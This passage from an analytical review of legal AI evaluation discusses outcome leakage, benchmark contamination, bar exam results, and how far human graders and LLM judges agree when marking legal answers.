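Leakage matters most when models predict outcomes, because a prediction is useful only before the court has decided. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) studied 33,158 claims before the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. Their models had to predict whether the worker won, lost or got some other result. The inputs were a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts, which language models had extracted from the published judgment. Such a summary can reveal the result, for example if it includes the phrase "claimant failed to".

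The best system was a simple classifier that gives weights to three-word phrases. It scored 62.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes. A language model picked out 200 of its 5,000 phrases as likely to reveal the result. Watson's group then ran three experiments:

- A classifier that saw only the 200 suspicious phrases scored 56.1.
- The original classifier scored 60.9 when the researchers removed those phrases from the test texts.
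- A classifier trained from the start without the phrases scored 61.6.

A model can therefore get most of its score from the suspicious phrases, but it can score almost as well without them. Watson and colleagues conclude that researchers can still use published judgments if they check them for leaks.

This conclusion depends on the list of phrases, which is unreliable. A law professor and a doctoral student independently checked 30 phrases and agreed on 73% of them. The language model agreed with the professor on only 53%. The list probably contains harmless phrases, such as "unauthorised deduction from", which is part of the usual name for a claim about unpaid wages. A worker's lawyer would know that name before the hearing, and some kinds of claim succeed more often than others. The score of 56.1 therefore overstates what leaks contribute. The list probably also misses real clues, so the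 score of 61.6 may still depend partly on leaks.

Using only documents from before the decision would be a cleaner test. Watson's group cite a 2021 study of the European Court of Human Rights by Medvedeva and colleagues, in which models made less accurate predictions when they had only such documents. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because early documents may also lack facts that emerge later.

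Two legal experts who received the same summaries as the models scored about 51. The classifier had learned from 32,030 claims how often each kind succeeds, and it could use phrases that a lawyer wouldn't think to treat as clues, so its higher score doesn't mean it understands employment law better than the experts do.

Watson's task held up better than UA-JudgeExam after the leaks were removed, partly because the repairs were different. Watson's group deleted the clues and kept the claims, while Ovcharov deleted whole questions and left the wording of the others unchanged. Watson's group also retrained the classifier after the repair. Nobody tested whether a much stronger model could find clues in the cleaned summaries.

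### Items the models may have seen before

Exam questions are especially likely to be in training data because students and tutors repost them. The BenchMarker audit found 45% of a sample of MMLU items online. Ten models averaged 85% on those items and 75% on the rest. Some of that gap may be because widely copied practice questions are easier. Across the audit's 12 benchmarks, leaving out the items found online did not change the ten models' ranking.

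Direct evidence on MMLU's law questions is weak. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, had GPT-4o reword questions to describe key people or things indirectly instead of naming them. Six models' average accuracy in professional law fell from 63.5% to 43.7%. But the sample had only about 17 law questions, so the average drop was three or four questions per model. The rewording may also have removed a fact needed to answer a question, in which case even a model that knew the law would fail.

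A larger test uses SARA, a set of 376 questions that ask models to apply tax provisions to invented cases. LegalBench includes tasks based on it. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, asked models to pick the original wording of a SARA item from a list that also contained paraphrases. After correcting for guessing and for models' preference for certain answer positions, they estimated contamination at 24.5% to 29% for GPT-4o and 90.5% to 92% for Gemini 3 Pro. The method may overstate contamination in strong models because a language model wrote the paraphrases, and a strong model might recognise the one version written by a person without having seen it before.

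Kordjamshidi's group also changed the numbers in the cases, in the tax rules or in both, and recalculated the answers. On yes-or-no questions involving calculation, GPT-5 fell from 98% to 85% with new numbers in the cases and to 73% with new numbers in both. GPT-4.1, for which they had estimated much less contamination, stayed between 80% and 84%. They take these drops as a sign that contamination had inflated the original scores.

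Faulty answer keys could also explain the pattern. Nine models had scored at least 95% on the original questions, and all nine scored between 83% and 86% after the cases changed. Contamination estimates for seven of them ranged from about 47% to 92%. If memorization were the main cause, the most contaminated models should have lost the most, but GPT-5.1, which had the lowest estimate, lost 12 points, and Gemini 3 Pro, which had a higher one, lost 13. Faulty keys in about 15% of the new questions would produce a shared limit near 85%. This is a real possibility because Kordjamshidi's group checked only some of the new cases by hand. On questions without calculation, which the group only reworded, most scores hardly changed.

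Ovcharov tested whether models had memorized questions from the Ukrainian exam bank by hiding one of the wrong options and asking them to reproduce it word for word. A model can't derive that wording from the law, because the examiner invented it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close to the hidden wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so they had probably seen some of the bank. But when shown only the options, they were no better at picking the keyed answer on those questions than on the others, which suggests that memory doesn't explain their options-only scores.

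Comparing accuracy on older and newer court decisions can test for memorisation, since a model can't have memorised a decision published after its training ended. All nine models in Multi-Legal-Bench were slightly less accurate on decisions from 2025 onward than on those from 2023 or earlier, by 0.3 to 3.0 points. Two had finished training before 2025, and their accuracy fell no more than the others', so memory is unlikely to explain the decline. For the exam bank, the decisive test would need a model as strong as GPT-5.6 whose training ended before Ukraine published the questions in July 2024, but Ovcharov could not find one.

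## Exams written for people

Legal benchmarks often reuse exams that universities and licensing bodies wrote for people. Licensing exams in particular have human results, so a reader can compare a model with the candidates. In March 2023, for example, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated American bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers.

### How the bar exam works

Law graduates in the United States normally have to pass a state's bar exam before they can practise. Most states have adopted the Uniform Bar Examination, which the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a nonprofit organisation, writes. It takes 12 hours over two days. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, list its three parts:

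| Part | Content | Time | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate Bar Examination (MBE) | 200 multiple-choice questions | 6 hours | 200 |
| Multistate Essay Examination | 6 essay questions | 3 hours | 120 |
| Multistate Performance Test | 2 practical writing tasks | 3 hours | 80 |

The MBE's seven subjects are civil procedure, constitutional law, contracts, criminal law and procedure, evidence, real property and torts. Most questions tell a short story. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (Bommarito and Katz, 2022) reprints a sample question in which a train hits a man's car, and the railroad wants a neighbour to testify that the train always sounds its whistle. Although she wasn't there that day, the court can admit her testimony as evidence of a routine practice.

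The essays also require candidates to know the law by heart, but the performance test supplies it. Candidates get a file of facts and a small library of cases and statutes from invented states, and write the kind of document a junior lawyer would. One task from July 2022 was a memo about annulling a marriage when two states' laws might apply.

Candidates need between 260 and 273 points to pass, depending on the state, and a high score on one part can make up for a low score on another. About one in five fails on the first attempt. According to *The Multistate Bar Examination (MBE)*, in NCBE's magazine *The Bar Examiner*, raw scores from different sittings aren't comparable because some sittings have harder questions, so candidates also get a scaled score. NCBE also includes unscored trial questions, so it can see how a question performs before it counts, which few makers of AI benchmarks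 can do.

According to The Bar Examiner, passing the bar exam assures the public that new lawyers can "competently advise and represent clients" and draft legal documents ethically. The exam is the last of several filters, and candidates typically have seven years of higher education by the time they take it. It tests general principles instead of the law of any particular state, so new lawyers still have to learn much of the law that clients will ask about.

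### The 2026 redesign

NCBE has begun to replace this exam with the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination. The new exam takes nine hours and covers the MBE's seven subjects plus business associations, with family law to be added in 2028 (NCBE, 2026). It tests legal knowledge and seven skills: research, writing, spotting and analysing issues, investigating facts, advising clients, negotiating, and managing client relationships.

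The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) chose the subjects and skills for the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination through a nationwide study of what newly licensed lawyers do. NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) reports that 2,640 people finished the first sitting in July. Fifty-two jurisdictions plan to use the exam by July 2028.

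A study of lawyers' work is good evidence that an exam covers the right topics, but finding out whether people who score higher also serve clients better would take data on their later careers. The redesign should also make the exam a better test for AI systems, because it includes tasks such as advising and negotiating that four-option questions leave out. But candidates still answer on a screen, about a fictional client.

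### GPT-4 and the 90th percentile

In December 2022, Bommarito and Katz tested GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, on a practice MBE. With the best of many prompts and settings, it got 50.3% right, compared with 68% for the average student. It reached a passing level in evidence and torts but not overall.

A few months later, Katz and colleagues gave GPT-4 all three parts of the exam. It got 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions right and did better than the average student in five of the seven subjects. It scored below average in torts (64.9% against 71%) and constitutional law, but each subject had about 25 questions, so gaps of that size could easily be luck. It averaged 4.2 points out of 6 on both the essays and the performance tasks. Its total score was 297 (298 in OpenAI's report), well above any state's pass mark.

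The claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% has much less support than the claim that it passed. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that OpenAI gave no source for the percentile and that NCBE doesn't publish percentiles for the exam. The figure most likely came from a chart from the February 2019 Illinois bar exam, where a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile.

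February is a misleading month to choose, because many of its candidates failed in July and are trying again. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of 710 candidates were repeat takers. The median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July, so the same result looks much better against the February group. Martínez worked out where GPT-4 would stand in others:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and performance tasks |
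|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

The July figures come from an Illinois chart. For the last two groups, Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal distribution and estimated its mean and standard deviation from NCBE's data. The 15th-percentile estimate is probably a little too low, because Martínez counted everybody with at least 135 points on the written half as passing. Some people pass with fewer points because they did well on the MBE, and others score higher and fail. If the two halves correlate at 0.7, the same distributions put GPT-4's written answers at about the 20th percentile of those who passed, still far below the 90th.

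Martínez also doubts the written score. Official graders are trained, use detailed marking guides and first mark 30 anonymous practice essays to make sure they apply the same standard. Two members of Katz's group, a law professor and a practising lawyer, marked GPT-4's answers by comparing them with good answers that Maryland had published. Nobody knows what scores those answers had received. The group also gave GPT-4 the essay questions one sub-question at a time, which improved its answers.

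Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't reproduce the official process, and say they marked conservatively. Lawyers outside the team gave samples the same or higher marks. GPT-4 would have passed even with considerably lower marks, since it scored 28 points above the usual threshold of 270. Its percentile is more sensitive to the marking, since nine fewer points on the written half would have moved its written answers from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates.

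Martínez replicated the multiple-choice result almost exactly, at 75.6%. In another experiment, GPT-4 scored 70.9% when the prompt contained only an instruction and 79.5% when it also included worked examples. Those scores correspond to the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time candidates, so a model's rank on an exam depends partly on the prompt.

The original researchers rejected Martínez's lower figure, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, and the higher one is still cited. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) cites a bar exam result near the 90th percentile for comparison.

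### Choosing an answer and writing one

Current models almost certainly beat GPT-4's 75.7% on the MBE, but few have published scores on it, so exams in other countries are a better guide. GPT-5.6 scored 96% on a sample from Ukraine's exam for future appeal judges, which leaves the exam little room to separate the best models.

Smaller systems can still do much worse in some areas of law than in others. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) describes a small open model that specialises in Japanese law and can look up statutes. On the multiple-choice part of the Japanese bar exam, it earned 87% of the points in civil law but 49% in constitutional law, where a candidate needs at least 40%. The paper suggests that constitutional questions depend more on past court decisions, which the system's collection of statutes doesn't cover well.

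The model also earned only a third of the points on questions that require a true-or-false judgement on each of four or five statements. A single wrong judgement loses all the points for that question. If the model's mistakes were independent, it judged roughly 76% to 80% of the statements correctly, so a model can score low on this format despite fairly good knowledge.

The Taiwanese benchmark *TW-LegalBench* (2026) finds much larger differences between models on written answers than on multiple choice. GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, an open Chinese model, were within 3% of each other on multiple choice, but Qwen3-235B got more than twice as many of the essay questions right. Five models reached the pass mark for the bar exam, but none reached the one for the judges and prosecutors exam, which has the same questions and weights the subjects differently.

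*LEXam* allows a closer comparison because it has both formats. Its paper reports on 2,841 open questions and 1,660 four-option questions from Zurich law exams held between 2016 and 2023. For the open questions, three language models each compare an answer with the professor's, and the answer receives the lowest of the three marks.

GPT-5 scored highest of the paper's 26 models on both formats, with 70.2 out of 100 on open questions and 62.7% on multiple choice. Newer models do better, with GPT-5.6 scoring 80.8% on the multiple-choice questions. Models of every kind scored higher on international law than on Swiss law, and higher on public law than on private law, which includes ordinary clients' contract and family disputes.

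The two LEXam scores correlate at about 0.88 across the 26 models. A model that is good at choosing answers therefore tends to be good at writing them, but much of that correlation comes from the huge distance between the weakest and strongest models. Among models of similar ability, the multiple-choice score is a poor guide. Six of them scored between 46% and 50% on multiple choice, a range barely wider than chance would produce, while their written scores ran from 27 to 55:

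| Model | Multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 47.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.5% | 54.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 48.2% | 47.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 47.8% | 44.4 |
| GPT-5 nano | 47.1% | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.6% | 52.5 |

The best recent models write good answers to exam questions, at least as graded by other models. In *GPBam* (2026), a set of 81 German public-law cases, Claude Opus 5 scored 76.4 out of 100 and Gemini 3.7 Flash 67.1, while the best open model scored 43.8. Three language models marked the answers against expert solutions. As a check, they also marked a well-written expert solution to the wrong case, which got zero. This rules out credit for style alone, but the check was easy to pass because the judges were given the correct solution.

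### Experts mark the Japanese bar exam

Human experts marked the answers in a study of the writing test of Japan's bar exam, which everyone must pass to become a judge, prosecutor or attorney there. In one of the test's long questions, a trader with a single truck agrees to buy five kilograms of matsutake mushrooms for 500,000 yen, payable on delivery at the seller's warehouse. Several more events follow, and the candidate has to decide whether the seller can claim the price.

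*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) uses 21 questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams, three in each of the seven compulsory subjects. GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus answered each question three times: once without help, once with sample answers to other questions, and once with both sample answers and the relevant statutes. Seven members of a Japanese law faculty, one per subject, marked the 189 answers.

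The average score was 25.6 out of 100, and in the real exam a score below 25 means immediate failure. The experts rated 162 answers as poor, 17 as adequate, 10 as good and none as excellent. Supplying the statutes raised Claude 3 Opus's score from 30.4 to 37.1 but barely helped the other two models. In their comments, the experts criticized how the models applied the law to the facts nearly as often when the models had the statutes as when they didn't.

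A law graduate then checked every statute and court decision that the answers mentioned. Of 2,575 mentions of statutes, 14.8% were false, meaning that the provision didn't exist or didn't contain what the answer claimed. Of 441 mentions of court decisions, 66.9% were false.

All three models are now old, and Claude Opus 5's results on German cases suggest that newer models would score much higher. The graders also saw no answers by real candidates, so a strict grader could have lowered every model's marks in a subject. This could explain some of the gap between civil law, where no combination of model and prompt averaged more than 18.3, and constitutional law, where o3 reached 51.3. On multiple choice, however, the small specialised model did best in civil law and worst in constitutional law. The two studies can't show why the patterns differ, because the models were different and each subject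 had its own grader, but they suggest that results from one exam format aren't enough to conclude that a model is "good at civil law".

### Why a pass means more for a person than for a model

People rightly infer a lot about a candidate who passes, because a person's legal skills tend to go together. Someone who can apply the rules of evidence to an exam question has usually also learned to read a contract, to notice when a client has left something out, and to look up a case before citing it. The exam can therefore test only some of these skills and still indicate whether the candidate has the others.

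The strength of this inference depends on a correlation. Let *x* be a candidate's exam score and *w* a skill that the exam doesn't test, both measured in standard deviations from the average. If the two have a correlation of ρ, the best straight-line prediction of the skill is

ŵ = ρ · x

If the correlation ρ between exam scores and an untested skill is 0.6, a candidate one standard deviation above average on the exam would probably be about 0.6 standard deviations above average in that skill. But a ρ measured among law graduates may not hold for language models, which learned from text instead of through law school and work. The correlation for models has to be measured on models, which is one purpose of the tests that compare their scores on questions with their scores on legal research.

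Memory is an obvious difference between people and language models. The bar exam is a closed-book test with an average of 108 seconds for each multiple-choice question, so a person who does well must have studied for a long time. Martínez points out that GPT-4 takes it practically "open-book", because it stored so much text during training. Language models do this kind of recall most easily, though it would be impressive in a person.

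GPT-4's gap between 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half is weaker evidence of uneven skills than it seems. If the halves correlate at 0.7 in people, about one candidate in ten has a gap at least that large in the same direction. The Japanese study gives better evidence, because its models wrote organised legal answers but invented most of their precedents. A candidate who knew enough law to write such answers would rarely do that. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a paper by developers of a legal model at Thomson Reuters, reports a similar mismatch. Of five small models, Gemma 4 31B had the best LegalBench score (83.1%) and the worst score on Harvey's file-based tasks (34.2%). It may have failed at handling files and tools more than at law, but law firms would expect a new associate with good grades to be able to work through a folder of files.

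A new lawyer also usually has a supervisor who checks early work and can catch gaps the exam missed. The lawyer learns from the corrections. A model's makers may release it to millions of people on the same day, and a correction won't carry over to its next conversation unless someone has built a way to do that. This difference matters mainly for people who use a chatbot without a lawyer. A law firm can check a model's drafts as it checks a junior lawyer's, though it has to look for different mistakes.

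Mik (2024), in *Caveat Lector*, goes further and argues that language models can't do complex legal reasoning because they learn word patterns without understanding them. That claim is now hard to defend, given how well current models handle unfamiliar problems. But Mik is still right about the narrower point that producing legal text is only part of legal work, and that lawyers need expertise to know why a client needs the text and what it should achieve.

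### What exams are still good for

Exams remain useful for ruling models out. A person who can't tell whether a court would admit a piece of testimony shouldn't run a trial, and neither should a model. On LEXam, Llama 3.1 8B scored 24% on multiple choice, no better than guessing, and 10 out of 100 on the open questions. A firm can reject it without an expensive simulation of legal work. But as more models pass, exams rule out fewer of them, and they give a firm little help in choosing among the best.

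The performance test is the best evidence that exam success carries over to other tasks. Katz's group expected it to be harder for GPT-4 than the essays, because the model had to set aside the law it knew and use the invented law in the file. GPT-4 scored 4.2 on both and mostly avoided citing real cases that didn't apply. With only two tasks and informal marking, this is modest evidence against the view that models only recite.

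Exams also provide human scores for comparison, which benchmarks such as Legal Research Bench lack. A bar exam has a pass mark and thousands of human results, but comparing a model with them is fair only if the comparison uses the right group of people and the marking is the same for everyone. Examiners could mark models' answers this way with little extra work, since they already train graders and mark large numbers of scripts without names. They could mix in a few dozen answers by models.

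## How far expert graders agree

Examiners' marks are a fair measure only if different examiners would give similar marks, and examiners can easily differ on written legal answers. The answer key to an open-ended question is a lawyer's judgement, which another competent lawyer may not share.

### How graders mark written answers

Graders can mark against a reference answer or a rubric, or they can use blind pairwise preference, which needs neither. The grader sees two answers to the same question, without knowing who wrote them, and picks the better one. This suits questions without a single right answer, but it only ranks the answers, so a wrong answer can win if the other is worse. An LLM judge can use any of these three methods.

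### Agreement beyond luck

The simplest measure of consistency is raw agreement, the share of items on which two graders give the same mark. It overstates their consistency because they would sometimes agree by luck. For example, if two lawyers each marked 70 of the same 100 rubric points as met, choosing the points at random, they would still agree on 58 points on average.

| | Lawyer B: met | Lawyer B: not met |
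|---|---|---|
| **Lawyer A: met** | 62 | 8 |
| **Lawyer A: not met** | 8 | 22 |

They agree on 84 points. If each had picked 70 points at random, both would have marked "met" on about 49 and "not met" on about 9, so luck alone would produce 58 agreements. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. With *p_o* as the observed agreement and *p_e* as the agreement expected from luck,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.84 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.62

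A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These values mean the same for Krippendorff's alpha (α), which also works with more than two graders and can count close scores as partial agreement.

Both measures can mislead when nearly every mark is the same. Suppose the lawyers now mark a much better set of answers. Each marks 95 of 100 points as met, and they agree on 92. Chance alone would produce 90.5 agreements, so κ falls to 0.16 although raw agreement has risen. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) calls κ unstable in this situation and adds Gwet's AC2, which is less affected by lopsided marks. The low κ is still informative, because it reflects how rarely the lawyers agree on what is wrong. Both mark 91 points as met, but of the nine points that at least one lawyer marks as not met, they agree on only one.

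### Sixteen professors and 40 contract questions

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders et al., 2026) used blind preference to compare AI systems with law professors. Sixteen professors from 14 American law schools submitted questions that first-year students ask about contract law, and the researchers chose 40. One was whether someone who has promised $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz can revoke the promise when the swimmers are halfway there. The professors had marked this question as having a clear answer. Another question, which they considered open, was whether an aunt's promise to pay her nephew a stipend if he quits his job is binding.

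Each professor answered ten questions written by others. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40, and NotebookLM could also consult the casebook that all the professors teach from. The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons of the answers. They never judged their own answers and could not call a tie.

The professors who judged the answers preferred the AI answer in about 75% of the comparisons between an AI system and a professor. The judge who chose the AI answers least often still did so 56% of the time. Judges flagged 3.5% of the AI answers and 12.1% of the professors' answers as harmful to a student's learning. The share of answers flagged ranged from 1% to almost 40% for individual professors, but without the professor with the highest rate, the average would still be about 10%.

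The result is less informative about correctness. The judges chose the answer they would rather give a student, weighing clarity and usefulness along with accuracy, so a clear answer with a small mistake could beat a correct but cryptic one. In trial runs a comparison took 45 seconds on average, which is enough time for a contracts professor to notice a misstated doctrine but not to look anything up.

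The researchers also asked the professors to spend no more than three minutes on each answer and to avoid research, as they would with a queue of students waiting. An answer one standard deviation longer had nearly twice the odds of winning. Salinas's group had limited this advantage by telling the AI systems to keep to the professors' typical length, and length and style together did not account for all of the AI systems' lead.

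The harm flags come closer to measuring correctness, although a judge could also flag a correct answer for being too short to help. The results are good evidence that these systems explain basic contract law at least as well as a professor answering without preparation. They don't show what share of the answers are legally correct. They also cover only first-year contract doctrine, which rarely depends on recent rule changes or a single state's statute.

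Salinas and colleagues also argue that the professors applied a shared professional standard. When two professors judged the same pair of answers, they agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions and 65% to 68% on the other types. The researchers compare these figures with the lowest agreement arithmetically possible, given how often the judges preferred the AI answer. Exceeding that minimum is weak evidence of a shared standard, because agreement can never fall below it.

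Chance agreement is a better baseline. Two professors who each independently choose the AI answer 76% of the time will agree about 64% of the time. κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is between 0.35 and 0.40 for policy questions and about 0.1 or lower for the rest. One professor's verdict on a particular pair is therefore a poor guide to a colleague's. The professors may still have a common standard, because their shared preference for the AI answers may reflect one, and κ subtracts the agreement that preference produces. The 75% average is much more dependable because it rests on many verdicts.

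### Lawyers and AI products on the same questions

Vals AI's *VLAIR* report on legal research, published in October 2025, compared four AI products with lawyers from an American firm on 200 questions. Law firms supplied the questions and reference answers. The lawyers taking part could use any research tool except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians, who did not know where the answers came from, scored each one against the reference, and Vals AI averaged their scores. The AI products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%.

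Those totals depend on the weights, which were 50% for accuracy, 40% for authoritativeness (the quality of the cited sources) and 10% for appropriateness (whether the answer was clear and ready to share). A fully correct, clearly written answer with no citations would earn 60%, while an answer with an error that needed some revision could earn 83% if it was clear and cited the right sources. This weighting makes sense for a lawyer who has to check everything anyway, but much less for a client who will act on the answer. The AI products still beat the lawyers on each of the three criteria.

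Grading against the reference answers also penalised brevity. One question asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations and trade associations. The AI products scored 80% to 100%, while the lawyers scored 18% because they relied on the statute's definition and one weak case and did not explain the exceptions. Vals AI suggests that the lawyers often lost points because their style was shorter and more commercial. The lawyers scored zero less often than the AI products, though some of the products' zeros came from technical failures.

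On other questions, the lawyers did better because they knew the market. For example, one question asked about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed broker in California. The lawyers recognised it as a securities question and scored 100%. Several AI products treated it as a real estate question, and the products' scores ranged from 3% to 80%.

Vals AI also states that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers won the rest by an average of 9 points. Those margins imply an overall AI lead of about 21 points, but the total scores differ by only 5 to 9 points. The most likely explanation is that Vals AI compared the lawyers with the best AI answer to each question, which no single product could have matched.

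The report gives no figure for how often two evaluators agreed, and Vals AI could not explain at least one score. When asked about limits on campaign contributions, ChatGPT sent the user to official websites instead of answering, yet the evaluators gave it an average of half a point "for unknown reasons".

The products in the comparison were Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), the three largest legal research platforms were absent. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in, and vLex withdrew before publication, saying that the benchmark was not designed for enterprise tools. The study's terms let any vendor withdraw, so the 74% to 78% range covers only products whose makers were willing to have their results published.

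### Answers that beat the reference

Thomson Reuters tests its own legal assistant, CoCounsel Legal, on a private benchmark. *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard* (Alexander, 2026) describes the reference answers as "gold-standard" responses that attorneys draft and review. Three months later, *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) reported a comparison on 50 complex tasks, each of which would take a lawyer about six hours. Experienced attorneys judged CoCounsel's answer stronger than the reference answer on nearly 40% of them.

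This is a vendor's statement about its own product. Alexander, who is in charge of the product's reliability, doesn't say how many attorneys took part, whether they knew which answer was the machine's, or how often they agreed. Even if the procedure was sound, 19 wins out of 50 would be compatible with a true win rate from about 26% to 52%.

If the rate is roughly right, though, it is a problem for grading against reference answers. A grader who rewards similarity to the reference will mark down a better answer for departing from it. A rubric drawn from the reference has the same weakness, since it gives no credit for a defence that the reference's writer overlooked. The professors' three-minute answers on contract law would make an especially poor key, because their colleagues preferred the AI answer three times out of four.

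Benchmark makers can reduce the damage from flawed reference answers. Vals AI let its evaluators depart from a reference answer that was incomplete or had minor errors, which helps only if the evaluators know enough law to notice the flaws. Makers could also revise a reference answer whenever graders prefer a model's answer for a reason they can support with legal authority.

### Checking the LLM judge against attorneys

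OpenAI's GPT-5.4 assigns every score on Legal Research Bench, so Vals AI first compared its grading with that of three attorneys. The model and the attorneys marked 341 rubric points on 45 answers to 15 questions. GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys' majority on 87.4% of the points (κ = 0.72). The figure for humans is 83.4% (κ = 0.64), which makes the model look better than a single expert.

The two percentages are probably not comparable. The paper's text describes 83.4% as the attorneys' agreement with their own majority, but a table note describes it as agreement between pairs of attorneys. The note is more plausible, because the text's description would mean that the three attorneys split two to one on half of the points. Matching a majority is easier than matching one colleague, since a majority vote removes individual mistakes.

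If pairs of attorneys agreed on 83.4% of the points, the three attorneys split on about a quarter of them. A rough correction from these published figures puts the agreement between the judge, GPT-5.4, and a single attorney at about 79% to 87%, depending on how often the judge matched the majority on the split points. GPT-5.4 therefore seems to grade about as consistently as a fourth attorney would.

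However, an answer passes only if it meets every rubric point, so an error on one point can change the final score. GPT-5.4 rejected about one in ten of the points that a majority of the attorneys had accepted (7.0% of all points). If those errors fell at random, an answer that met all nine points of a typical rubric would pass only about 37% of the time. The errors evidently cluster, because GPT-5.4's overall verdict matched the majority's on 86.7% of the 45 answers, close to the human figure of 87.9%. With so few answers, either figure could easily be off by five percentage points or more.

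Several other studies have compared graders in similar ways:

- Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, turned Korean court judgments into lists of issues, such as whether a death was an accident under an insurance policy. Graders marked whether an answer raised each issue and whether it reached the court's conclusion.
- *PRBench* (2025) had two experts and several LLM judges mark rubric points for 101 professional tasks.
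- *LexRubric* (2026) compared an LLM judge with three legal experts on open-ended legal tasks.
- Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, asked three senior law students and three LLM judges to rate GPT-5.4's analyses of freedom-of-expression cases at the European Court of Human Rights.

| Study | What graders marked | Human graders with each other | LLM judge with human graders |
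|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Research Bench | Points met or not | κ 0.64 | κ 0.72 (with the majority) |
| *PRBench* | Points met or not | κ 0.59 | κ 0.54 to 0.61 |
| *LexRubric* | Rubric points | – | κ 0.59 |
| Lee and colleagues | Issues raised and decided correctly | α 0.87 | α 0.62 to 0.74 (stronger judges) |
| Raina and colleagues | Thoroughness, from 1 to 5 | α 0.09 | rank correlation 0.16 to 0.33 |

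Going by the PRBench figures, an LLM judge can be about as consistent as a second expert, but the Korean lawyers agreed with each other much better than any LLM judge agreed with them. The LLM judge that Lee's group examined most closely was too lenient, because it accepted legal concepts that merely resembled the right one. Lawyers are trained largely to tell such concepts apart, so these errors are more worrying than the same number of random ones.

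Narrow questions also produce more consistent grades than broad ones. Lee and colleagues had ten LLM judges score the same answers issue by issue and then with one overall mark from 0 to 10. The judges agreed with each other more on the issue-by-issue scores, even though they were given the full judgment for the overall mark.

### Consistent judges and uncertain students

The study of the European Court of Human Rights has by far the lowest agreement in the table. Each student compared GPT-5.4's analyses with the Court's own reasoning. For each of four steps, such as asking whether the restriction on speech had a legal basis, the student recorded whether GPT-5.4 had taken the step and rated how thoroughly it had done so.

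The students agreed 97% of the time on whether a step was present, but κ was only 0.14 because the steps were almost always there and chance alone would have produced over 96% agreement. Their thoroughness ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but α was 0.09 because most ratings were near the top of the scale. Raina's group consider the low coefficients an artefact of this clustering. That is fair for the presence of a step, but the low α also means the students barely agreed on which analyses were better.

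The three LLM judges agreed with one another far more than the students did, with an α of 0.41 for thoroughness. But the judges' ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not valid, because they share a pattern of their own instead of tracking human judgement.

The warning is sound, but the students' ratings are too noisy to prove it. By a standard formula for averaged ratings, the average of three graders with an α of 0.09 is so unreliable that even a perfect judge could correlate with it only at about 0.48. GPT-5.5, the best of the judges, reached 0.33, so some of its shortfall from a perfect correlation comes from noise in the students' ratings. Students and judges did agree on the order of the three prompts the study compared, so averages over many answers can be reliable even when the grades for single answers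 are not.

### Mistakes by graders, or gaps in the law

When two lawyers disagree about an answer, one of them may have made a mistake, or the law may support both answers. Legal theorists have long debated this. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) recounts that critics of formalism held that legal rules often don't dictate a single outcome, and that the philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied that even hard cases have a right answer, which proper interpretation can find. Benchmark makers don't need to settle the debate, because even if Dworkin is right, two graders who disagree can't look up which of them has found the answer.

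Some disagreement between graders is plainly noise. In the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, the law professor Eric Posner describes how the marks for the first exam in a batch influence the later ones. *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026), which Posner worked on, reports that language models' marks on law exams correlated with a human grader's at up to 0.93 when the models had a detailed rubric. A correlation doesn't detect a grader who is uniformly too strict, but this one shows that a good rubric leaves little room for drift.

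Other disagreement comes from the law itself. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) looks for hard legal questions in appeal cases with a dissenting opinion, where judges had the same arguments and record but reached different conclusions.

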